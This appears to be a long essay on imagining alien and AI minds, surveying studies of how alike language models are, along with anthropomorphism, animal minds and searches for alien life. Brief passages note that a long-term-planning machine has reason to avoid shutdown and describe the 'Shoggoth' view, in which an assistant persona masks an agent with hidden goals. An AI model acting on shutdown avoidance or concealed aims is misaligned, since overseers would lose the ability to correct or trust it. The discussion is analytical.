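Gyges observes that anyone who accepts instrumental convergence already accepts that the space of minds has structure, and should also look for structure that leads to good outcomes. That is fair, although minds that use similar means needn't have similar goals. For example, Mark Waser proposed adding cooperation to Omohundro's list because it helps with so many goals, while Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman reached contrary conclusions. Even if Waser is right, minds could cooperate without caring about each other, as two merchants can for years.

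The best reason to expect AI systems to share human values is that they would acquire them from people. Gyges argues that developers could hardly build a capable AI with current methods without giving it a lot of information about people and what they want. This would be more like inheritance than independent convergence, so the argument would not apply to aliens. Learning about values is also easier than adopting them, and a successful con artist can understand what people value without sharing those values.

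### Two legs and a nose

Arguments that aliens would resemble us can present human traits as scientific necessities. Yudkowsky's *Humans in Funny Suits* parodies an explanation of why screen aliens look like human actors. In the parody, intelligent beings need hands, so they must convert a pair of legs into arms, and they must start with four limbs because otherwise they could not learn to walk upright. The original version of the essay adds that aliens must talk, so they need ears and lips, which would look out of place without a nose. Sexual selection then produces the nose, because nobody would want to mate with a creature that had no face.

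The first step resembles an argument that people make seriously. The Conversation attributes the apes' success with tools partly to walking on two legs, which frees the front limbs. That may be true of apes, but *A Skeptical Look at Aliens* (2011) points out that an animal ends up on two legs when it has only four limbs and gives up a pair for another purpose. A praying mantis has specialised front limbs and still walks on four legs. Many species could need something to hold tools with, but we have only two legs left for walking because of the body plan we inherited from fish.

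A sound argument therefore starts from a task and goes no further than what the task requires. We might conclude that a builder needs some way to manipulate objects, but we would need more evidence to conclude that it needs hands. An octopus reasoning as the parody does would decide that intelligence requires eight flexible arms, since nothing with stiff limbs could reach into a crevice for a crab. If the method leads each species to describe itself, it tells us nothing about minds in general.

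The same check works for claims about minds: whether they follow without assuming anything about humans. A machine with almost any long-term project has a reason to avoid being switched off, whether or not it resembles us. It doesn't follow that the machine would dread being switched off or resent the person who tried, because we draw those reactions from human minds, the kind we know best.

Yudkowsky gives natural selection as an example of something that builds complex machines without emotions, but his map of possible minds places it outside the region of minds. The example therefore leaves open whether a mind that plans and builds such machines would need some equivalent of emotions, such as a signal that a plan is going badly. If it did, that would be a reason to expect the signal, but not the human facial expressions that accompany it in television aliens.

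## How alike are the AI systems that exist?

A handful of companies have built most of the AI systems in use today, using similar methods and much of the same training text. That is a reason to expect these systems to be alike, but how alike they are depends on whether one compares different models, instances of one model, or models with people.

### Rivers and oaks

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different models produce different ideas. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests of the kind users make, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they match exactly and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.

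Two models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of the metaphors for time compared it to a river. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

Answers to the same request will usually be more alike than answers to unrelated requests, even when people write them, because they share a subject. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison. They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original answers passed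 that level two to three times as often, so sharing a subject did not explain all of the likeness. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team had human answers for comparison.

For *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), Davey, Adelöw and colleagues gave 23 models 390 prompts in 13 languages. Volunteers had already written about three answers to each prompt.

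| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

If all embeddings have a length of 1, the variance of a group of answers is 1 minus the average similarity of two answers from it. The similarities above therefore give a variance of 0.250 across models and 0.343 across people, so the models' answers varied about 73% as much as the people's. Of the models' 0.250, 0.143 is variation within each model, and the other 0.107, or 43%, comes from differences between models.

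The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which could affect the comparison. Davey and colleagues showed that length did not explain why a single model's answers resembled each other, but they reported no such check for answers from different models. Variety can also be a sign of failure, as when the smallest models seemed unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque because they were producing gibberish.

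Two other studies avoid the problem of length by asking for short answers. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. Individual models did at least as well as individual people, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even when the researchers compared only models from different companies.

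In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for a one-word answer, such as naming a tree, and repeated each request eight times. Single-word answers let him count exact matches without using embeddings. When asked for a tree, the models answered oak 95% of the time, while oak made up 31% of people's first answers in an older survey. Across the 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's.

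The comparison is rough because the people in that survey were American students from around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could. Countries are an easily explained exception. Two thirds of the students named the United States, whereas the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices across Japan, France and Canada.

### Different manners

Models differ more in how they write than in what they say. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between two answers to the same prompt from one model (D_within), between answers to the same prompt from different models (D_between), and between answers paired at random across prompts and models (D_random). They combined these into a similarity score:

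N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

N measures how close one model's answer is to another's, where 1 means as close as a second answer from the same model and 0 means no closer than a random answer.

| Measure | D_within | D_between | D_random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Overlap in wording | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
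| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Standard ways of closing an answer | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

This is almost the reverse of a planet of hats, since the models share much of their content and differ in their hats.

Qiu and colleagues also compared 15 models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026. Over time, each model's answers became more similar to each other on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Yet different models' answers moved 10% closer in overall meaning, as measured by embeddings, so someone who used only that measure would conclude that models are converging. The newer models sometimes also differed from the older ones in size and design, so the cause of these trends is unclear.

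Some differences between models are stable. When Parikh asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, named gouda in all eight runs, though the usual answer was cheddar. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a unique answer 32% of the time. But models that avoided the most popular answer mostly gave the same alternative. Of the condiments they named other than ketchup, 91% were mustard.

Parikh cites a project by the Center for AI Safety in which models gave nearly identical rankings when forced to choose between options. This suggests that the models have similar stated priorities, though some preferences, such as one for gouda, hardly count as values. The models may still behave differently. For example, two models could both rank honesty above profit but differ in how often they lie when lying is profitable.

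### Wrong in the same way

Models could give the same correct answer because it is correct, so their mistakes reveal more about how alike they are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

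More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This might mean that the best models share misconceptions. But agreement above the level expected from random guessing is also easy to reach, because test writers choose wrong answers that look plausible, and people fall for the same ones. If a test marks the wrong answer to a question as correct, good models should agree on the right answer and be counted as wrong. Such questions would make up a growing share of a model's errors as it improved.

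Shared errors limit the benefit of consulting several models. If fifteen models were each right 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a real vote among fifteen models. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

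Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. But if one model underrates an applicant, applying to the other firms helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

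### Do models draw the same map?

Models that give similar answers might also work similarly inside. A model represents each input as a long list of numbers, and inputs that it treats as related tend to have similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, even if one model learned from text and another from images. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

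*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of this idea by Gröger, Wen and Brbić. When they corrected the usual similarity measures for model size, the evidence that whole maps converge became much weaker. The maps still matched in which things were close neighbours. Two models might both place wolves next to dogs and cellos next to violins, but differ in how the animals as a group relate to the instruments. Gröger and colleagues called this more modest claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

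Even identical maps wouldn't imply identical aims, any more than two travellers with the same atlas must be going to the same city.

### Time is a sandwich

After a language model learns to predict text, developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers, and usually train it further by rewarding the answers they prefer. Any of these stages could make different models alike.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to change a model's favourite metaphors during fine-tuning. They started with a model that had only learned to predict text, and fine-tuned it on about a thousand examples. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor, but none concerned the five topics the researchers later tested. The model nevertheless had a clear favourite image for four of them. The researchers then added one example in which time is a sandwich. The fine-tuned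 model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers and didn't adopt the sandwich. One example was enough to strengthen an image the model already favoured, but the model needed five to seven copies of an example to adopt an implausible image.

Fortier and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences the model already has. Parikh's results mostly agree. Before fine-tuning, the models he examined ranked the most popular answer first among about six candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. A possible exception is that one model, asked to pick any word, never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts before fine-tuning but chose it 14% of the time afterwards. Companies also fine-tune on far more than a thousand examples, so they could presumably change more than one metaphor.

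Shared text therefore seems to be an important cause, though models don't simply repeat the most common words. "Potato" is more common in text than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers named it as a vegetable. Design also contributes. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a basic architecture raised agreement on errors by about 8 percentage points and coming from the same company by about 7.

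Models may also resemble each other because developers train them on other models' outputs. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why different companies' models are alike, but they can't test it because the companies keep their training data secret. DeepSeek did this with its own models when it trained a version of V3 on the outputs of a related model.

Later training can also make models less alike. That version and DeepSeek's later v3.2 were trained from the same original model, but other models were, on average, only about a third as likely to give v3.2's answers as the earlier version's. The gap shrank when Parikh asked for each model's most probable answer, which suggests that v3.2 differed mainly because it gave its less probable answers more often.

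### One model, many characters

An instance's behaviour depends on the model, everything in its context, and chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen piece then becomes part of the context, so one different word early on can lead to a different answer. Similarly, the cloned fish became different from one another in near-identical tanks. But if the software always picks the most probable piece, two instances of the same model with the same context should give nearly the same answer every time.

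Instructions can make a much larger difference. If one instance is told to argue for the prosecution and another for the defence, they will reach opposite conclusions about the same evidence. They still share the model's abilities and weaknesses.

Asking for variety helps less than one might expect, and instances told to be eccentric may well be eccentric in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling images. Among the answers that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about a third, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 44% of the answers were durian.

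These experiments used short prompts. Instances that work for hours on different tasks have more opportunity to diverge, because each one's context fills with its own earlier steps and their results.

### Human characters or alien minds?

Some researchers expect language models to behave like human characters because the models learn from human writing. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic call their version of this idea the persona selection model. As Pierucci and colleagues summarise it, a model learns to simulate many characters by predicting text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. One can then describe the assistant's beliefs and aims in roughly human terms.

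This would explain much of the likeness described above. If companies train their models on similar text and select a similar character from it, their assistants should resemble each other. It would also explain why instructions can bring out a different character so easily.

By contrast, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called advanced AI an "alien mind". He argues that it comes from a process fundamentally different from biological thought, and that it can't be compared with people on a single scale because it can surpass them in some respects and be different in others. This needn't conflict with the persona selection model, because a system could have a humanlike personality and a range of abilities that no person has had.

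Pierucci and colleagues show that people use "alien" for several different properties. The examples in this table are simplified.

| What is alien | Example | Could people understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | A system proves hard theorems but fails at simple puzzles | Yes |
| Goals | A system pursues an aim its developers didn't intend | Yes, if the aim is one people can describe |
| Ideas | A system proposes a sound experiment that no scientist was likely to think of | Yes, once they see it |
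| Concepts | A system relies on a distinction for which humans have no adequate concept | No |

The last row is their own subject. They argue formally that a model could draw more distinctions than people could ever describe. If its internal activity has *n* possible states, there are 2ⁿ ways to divide those states into two groups, and each division is a possible distinction. With 300 states, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible distinctions. In an idealised model with infinitely many states, the distinctions outnumber all finite descriptions.

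The argument is correct, but it applies to human brains too, and nearly all of those distinctions would be useless to a brain or a model. Pierucci and colleagues accept that experiments would have to show whether trained models use any of the indescribable ones. The lack of a word for a distinction wouldn't be enough to prove that they do. English doesn't have separate basic words for light and dark blue, as Russian does, but English speakers can still see the difference.

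There is better evidence that models use some of the same concepts as people. Researchers have found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing requests. Removing it makes a model refuse much less often, and adding it makes the model refuse more. They have found similar patterns for personality traits. In each case they started with a human concept and searched for a matching pattern, so they were bound to find familiar concepts first.

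The one-word answers don't depend on such a search, and they also look human. In the 14 categories with full survey data, 92% of the models' favourite answers had also been given by at least one person. But the models left out much of what people say. Orange made up 14% of people's first answers for a fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

Models also seem to differ from people in what they pick out as important in a text. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that models largely agree with each other about this, but only weakly with human readers. But people are also inconsistent. In an older experiment, the same readers chose different sentences when asked again later.

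Fluent conversation is weaker evidence of a human-like mind than it may seem. Freire and colleagues note that users attributed understanding and empathy even to ELIZA, an early chatbot that followed very simple rules.

Marks and colleagues also consider a view they call the Shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On this view, the model is an agent with its own, possibly inscrutable, goals, and the assistant is only a part it plays. If so, the instances arguing for the prosecution and the defence would be one actor playing two roles, and the variety of characters would not be evidence of a variety of aims. Researchers can't easily test this through ordinary conversation, because a good enough actor would say the same things as the character. They might be able to test it by looking inside the model, if they could recognise the actor's goals there.

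### What carries over to the next system?

It is reasonable to expect one of today's language models to suggest much the same ideas as another and to share many of its mistakes, so people who generalise from one AI to another are partly right. It is also safe to assume that every copy of a model has the same faults, but copies may behave differently because their instructions and histories may be very different. Similar answers about trees and metaphors are weak evidence that models from different companies would behave alike when they have power or a reason to deceive.

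These expectations apply to systems that learn from human text and go through similar later training. Such systems form a fairly natural class, which the set of all possible AIs does not. A program that learned entirely by playing games against itself would have no human characters to select from, so the persona selection model would give no reason to expect a human-like personality. Even a language model could be less conventional if its developers rewarded variety.

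If today's models are alike mainly because they read the same text, a system that learned from other sources should have different favourites and make different mistakes. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, a capable system of this kind should still arrive at a similar picture of the world, because it is learning about the same world. Neither explanation implies that it would have the same goals.

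## What helps in imagining minds unlike ours, and what overcorrects?

The commenter who compared warnings about bias to advice about drinking wanted to know where the error is likely. General warnings leave that out and seem to do little good. For example, it seemed to help little to tell students to draw wildly different animals or to think of God as radically different from a human.

In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky suggested that studying history, or living for a year in a very different culture, might help writers see their own culture as a special case, though he hadn't tried living in one himself. One reader who had lived in very different cultures replied that they still couldn't imagine a mind without emotions. This is only one person's experience, but it makes sense, because living in other cultures shows people how humans differ, and the hardest differences to imagine are in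 traits that all humans share.

### Starting from needs

Ward's group had more success with a specific instruction. In three experiments, people imagined life on other planets. The researchers encouraged some to think of particular Earth animals, and others to think about the planet's conditions and what anything living there would need to survive. Those who thought about conditions and needs invented more novel creatures.

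This fits Ward's idea of the path of least resistance. People who start from a dog tend to keep its four legs and tail. The instruction "it has to find food in the dark" gives them a starting point without those features, whereas "be wildly different" only tells them to move further from the dog.

But a novel creature isn't necessarily a likely one. On a sunlit planet, an animal with eyes may be a better guess than one without. The experiments also concerned creatures, not temperaments, and didn't test whether people imagined more variety among a species' members. Someone who lists what a mind "needs" could easily include company or privacy, which are human needs.

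It probably helps to think about an alien's needs before looking at other people's aliens, because people tend to copy examples they have just seen. Smith, Ward and Schumacher found this in all three experiments in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (1993). Ward, Patterson and colleagues describe such copying as inadvertent, which would explain why telling people to avoid it has so little effect.

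### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have tested another instruction, though not on imagined minds. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies with conflicting results on whether it deters murder. Students tended to think the study they agreed with was better, even when told to be as objective as possible. The bias largely disappeared among students told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

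In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car. The experts' estimates followed whatever price the customer had mentioned first, but less closely if the customer also asked what might be wrong with that price. Heiphetz offers this kind of anchoring as one reason people imagine a human-like God, so the same question might help there too. However, someone asked why an alien might not feel jealousy has much less knowledge to draw on than a mechanic asked why a car might be worth less.

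Asking for too many alternatives can also backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently, which is hard, saw the actual outcome as more inevitable. Similarly, someone who tries to list a dozen ways aliens might differ from us, and runs out after three, may decide that aliens must be rather like us.

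### A procedure, tried on "AIs will be coldly logical"

None of these researchers proposed the following procedure, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is a suggestion that combines their findings with the distinction between a group's average and its spread. Before accepting a claim about an unfamiliar group of minds, one can ask:

1. Which process produced these minds?
2. What is their average on the trait in question, and, separately, how much do they differ from each other?
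3. Which other traits might matter, including some that animals or machines have and people don't?
4. How much does one observed member reveal about the rest?

The claim that AIs will be coldly logical covers too many systems to judge as a whole, but it can be considered for today's chatbots. Their developers train them on human writing, which is full of jokes, grief and bad arguments, and then reward the answers that people prefer, which are seldom cold. Training on problems with checkable solutions should make a chatbot more logical, but that is no particular reason to expect it to be cold.

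When imagining an unfamiliar mind, it helps to consider the whole process that shaped it, including the later stages. Cato Unbound's *Evolution Won't Go Away* (2014) quotes Robin Hanson's argument that aliens a million or a billion years more advanced than us would reflect their final environment far more than the one they first evolved in. Barkow, Hanson's opponent, replies that evolution can be fast or extremely slow, and that something that works very well is under no pressure to change. Both points apply to chatbots, because later training can replace what a model learned from text or leave it unchanged if it already earns rewards.

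The second question shows that the claim concerns two traits. Because of Vulcans, people expect coldness and logic together, but a chatbot can be warm and illogical. Suppose people's writing at work averages 0 for warmth, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone might guess that chatbots average 0.5, with an uncertainty of τ = 0.5 about that average, and that individual chatbots vary around it with a standard deviation of σ = 0.8, depending on the model and its instructions. The guess for any one unfamiliar chatbot then has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.8²), or about 0.94. This gives a chance of about 30% that the chatbot is colder than the average human writer. These numbers are invented, but an estimate like this is more useful than a slogan because someone could check it by rating real replies.

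Considering animals and machines helps people think of traits they would miss by comparing themselves with their neighbours. An octopus's partly independent arms might prompt someone to ask whether a chatbot's explanation of its answer comes from the same process that produced the answer. Machines bring to mind other traits, such as being exactly copyable and being sensitive to small changes in wording. For someone who plans to rely on a chatbot's logic, whether it answers a reworded question the same way matters more than whether it is emotionally cold.

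The evidence that distant comparisons lead to new ideas is mixed. Chan and Schunn (2014) cite five studies in which distant comparisons helped people produce very new concepts and three that did not replicate the effect. One explanation they discuss for the effect is that a distant comparison lets people jump to another part of the range of possible ideas instead of searching nearby. If so, the choice of comparison should matter, since a jump can also lead to useless ideas.

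Suppose someone gets a curt reply from a chatbot and takes it as proof that the model is cold. Asking again in a new conversation would help rule out chance, and changing the model's instructions would show how much those instructions matter. Neither test would reveal much about another company's model, since models differ more in manner than in content. A mistake in reasoning is more likely than a curt tone to recur in other copies of the model, and somewhat more likely to recur in competing models.

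Finally, one can consider the opposite claim. If someone had said that AIs will be moody, that would have been just as easy to explain, because AIs learn from moody people. So the fact that "coldly logical" sounds natural for a machine is poor evidence that AIs will be that way. The claim that they will be moody has no better support, because warm writing doesn't show that a chatbot feels anything.

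All this takes more effort than most people will make, and for some purposes a shortcut is fine. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that the best a writer can do may be to invent "hypothetical humans", who differ from us in one or two important ways. His example was a novel whose aliens have three sexes instead of two. This is a good way to explore a single difference, but treating it as a forecast would mean assuming that real aliens share everything the writer left unchanged.

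### What it is like to be a bat

The procedure helps someone estimate how a mind will behave, but it doesn't let them experience what that mind experiences. In his 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that this may be impossible. In Nagel's terms, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be it. He assumed that bats are conscious, but they perceive the world mainly by echolocation, which is unlike any of our senses. He argued that a person who imagines having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth and hanging upside down all day learns only what it would be like for a person to live as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

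Nagel argues that studying the bat's brain wouldn't solve the problem, because science progresses by describing things in ways that don't depend on a particular point of view. That works for lightning, but an experience is essentially tied to the point of view of whoever has it.

Nagel thought that bats could have experiences even if we can't imagine them. He pointed out that intelligent Martians who couldn't imagine what it is like to be human would be wrong to say that it isn't like anything. He also admitted in a footnote that imagining a bat's experience might be easier than he supposed, because blind people who locate objects by echoes might be able to imagine it by extending their own.

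Daniel Dennett replied that we can learn a great deal about a bat's experience from the outside, including which differences it can detect and which it ignores. He doubted that anything important would be left over. Nagel's supporters answer that they were asking about what is left over.

People can predict a bat's behaviour without knowing how an echo feels to it. Around 1940, Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos let bats fly through a room hung with wires. Blindfolded bats still avoided the wires, but bats with blocked ears or mouths hit many more of them. The researchers learned from this that bats need their ears and mouths to find their way.

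Biologists do the same with natural selection, which presumably has no experiences to share. Natural selection usually produces roughly equal numbers of males and females, even in species where a few males do most of the mating and a planner who wanted the population to grow would produce far more females. Ronald Fisher made the explanation famous in 1930. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if there are nine females to each male, the average male has nine times as many offspring as the average female. Parents who produce more sons than others therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency to produce sons spreads until the numbers are about even. Someone who asked what they would do in evolution's place, instead of doing this simple arithmetic, would get the ratio wrong.

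Djorgovski suggests that we may be to advanced aliens what household pets are to us. Pets share our planet and our evolutionary history, yet they can't understand our science or most of our culture. This is possible, but it doesn't rule out predicting some of the aliens' behavior. A dog can learn that its owner leaves the house at eight without knowing what a job is.

Prediction isn't always enough. Nagel's limit matters to someone deciding how to treat an animal, because they want to know whether it suffers, and they might not be able to tell even if they could predict its movements perfectly.

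### Denying a likeness that is there

Someone who has learned to distrust human comparisons may start rejecting good ones. In the 1990s the primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for blindness to the human-like characteristics of other animals, or to our own animal-like characteristics. For example, chimpanzees often kiss and embrace after a fight. De Waal called this reconciliation, and thought a deliberately neutral phrase such as "post-conflict mouth-to-mouth contact" hid a real similarity to human behavior.

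In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability when a lower one would do, which seems to favour the neutral phrase. De Waal answered that assuming a likeness between species can be simpler. If two closely related species act alike in similar situations, one inherited mechanism can explain both, whereas denying the likeness requires two mechanisms that happen to produce the same result.

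His argument is strong for chimpanzees, weaker for more distant relatives, and doesn't apply to chatbots, which inherited nothing from our ancestors. A chatbot may apologise because people apologise in the text it learned from, and it could have learned the words without the regret. That possibility is a reason to look for other evidence of regret, but it doesn't show that regret is impossible.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) call a related error "negative anthropocentricism". This is the belief that some capabilities and qualities are for humans only, so an AI cannot have them simply because it isn't made of carbon, or for some similar reason. It can rule out a capability before anyone has looked for it, whereas anthropodenial overlooks or explains away a likeness that an animal already shows.

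A claim they discuss elsewhere in the survey shows how this can happen. People know how to do many things that they can't explain, such as walking. Some critics infer that only humans can have such knowledge, because nobody could write it into a program. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI can do a growing range of things through methods such as neural networks and deep reinforcement learning. These systems learn from examples or by trial and error, so nobody has to write the knowledge down. The critics mistook people's inability to explain what they know for a limit on what machines can do.

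The survey also argues that much of what AI does today would once have seemed impossible. That should make people less confident in calling things impossible, but it doesn't show that any particular prediction is wrong. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy set out to rebut sceptics, and their term could be misused against anyone who doubts an AI's abilities. Someone who says a model can't plan a week's work because it failed when they tried it is offering evidence, which may be poor but doesn't depend on what the model is made of.

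Treating every strange mind as beyond understanding is also an overcorrection. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that aliens who don't make sense "are basicly all the same alien". Someone who calls octopuses, beehives and language models equally unfathomable repeats the planet of hats fallacy by reducing them all to one trait, strangeness. The economist who wanted more specific warnings mentioned a similar risk. Critics often complain that economists' models describe a generic social intelligence and leave out what is specific to human society. A description that avoids every human assumption may be too general to be informative about any particular mind.

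### Listening for radio, looking for heat

Astronomers who look for extraterrestrial intelligence have to make assumptions to decide where to point a telescope and what to record. The radio pioneers Marconi, Nikola Tesla and Thomas Edison assumed too much. All three believed they had detected signals from Mars, but Djorgovski notes that they were working with frequencies of a few kilohertz. Such waves can't pass through the Earth's ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the atmosphere that none of them knew about.

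The first modern radio search, in 1960, was led by Frank Drake. He also devised an equation to estimate *N*, the number of civilisations in our galaxy with which we could communicate:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The first three terms are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, and the number of planets that can support life. The next three are the fraction of those planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of civilisations that develop technology to send signals into space. *L* is how long they send signals.

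Slijepcevic objects that searches of this kind recognise only observers with human-like intelligence and technology. That is true, but the equation isn't meant to count minds. A planet of intelligent octopuses without transmitters would add nothing to *N*, and a radio telescope couldn't find them anyway. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude from radio silence that the galaxy has no other minds.

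Researchers who search for alien radio signals or laser pulses assume that advanced civilisations exist. According to Djorgovski, they also assume that these civilisations want to announce themselves, use technology like Earth's in the mid-twentieth century, and send something we can understand. He considers this combination of traits highly unlikely, although he respects the researchers for doing what they can with the tools they have.

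A search for waste heat assumes less, because any civilisation that uses energy must give off heat, whatever it wants and whether or not it knows about us. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for the infrared glow of huge structures built around stars to capture their light. This search still assumes that some civilisations use enormous amounts of energy, an assumption that may reflect our own history of growing energy use. It also produces more false alarms, because dust around a star can give off a similar glow.

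An invented example shows the drawback of this. Suppose ten in a million stars have a civilisation that gives off noticeable heat, and only one of those ten also sends radio signals towards us. Dust or another natural cause makes one in a thousand ordinary stars look just as warm, while false radio alarms occur at only one star in ten million.

| | Heat search | Radio search |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations it would detect | 10 | 1 |
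| Expected false alarms | about 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a given detection is real | about 1% | about 91% |

The heat search finds ten times as many civilisations, but the astronomers can't tell which of its detections are civilisations. A real search had a similar problem in 2024, when a team called Project Hephaistos examined about five million stars and picked out seven with unexplained infrared heat. Other astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of them, and suggested that the heat came from dusty galaxies far behind the stars.

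Djorgovski also favours using machine learning to look for anything unusual in the huge quantities of data telescopes now collect. This makes the fewest assumptions about aliens, though people still choose which wavelengths to record and what counts as unusual. It is also the least specific method, because most oddities will have natural causes. When Jocelyn Bell Burnell noticed strangely regular radio pulses in 1967, she and her colleagues half-jokingly named the source LGM-1, for "little green men". It turned out to be a spinning neutron star, the first known pulsar. Astronomers can reduce such false alarms by using a broad search to choose targets and a more specific one to check them.

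The lack of any sign of aliens so far also tempts people to imagine them all as alike. Djorgovski suggests that advanced civilisations may not want to conquer the galaxy as Europeans conquered much of the world, and that expecting them to do so projects human history onto them. This is a sensible correction to our picture of the typical civilisation, but it explains the silence only if it holds for every civilisation that could have reached us. If each had an independent 5% chance of expanding, the chance that none did would be 77% with five civilisations (0.95⁵), but only about 0.6% with a hundred (0.95¹⁰⁰). So if there have been many civilisations, a lack of interest in expanding explains the silence only if they share it almost without exception, or if something else holds back the few that want to expand.
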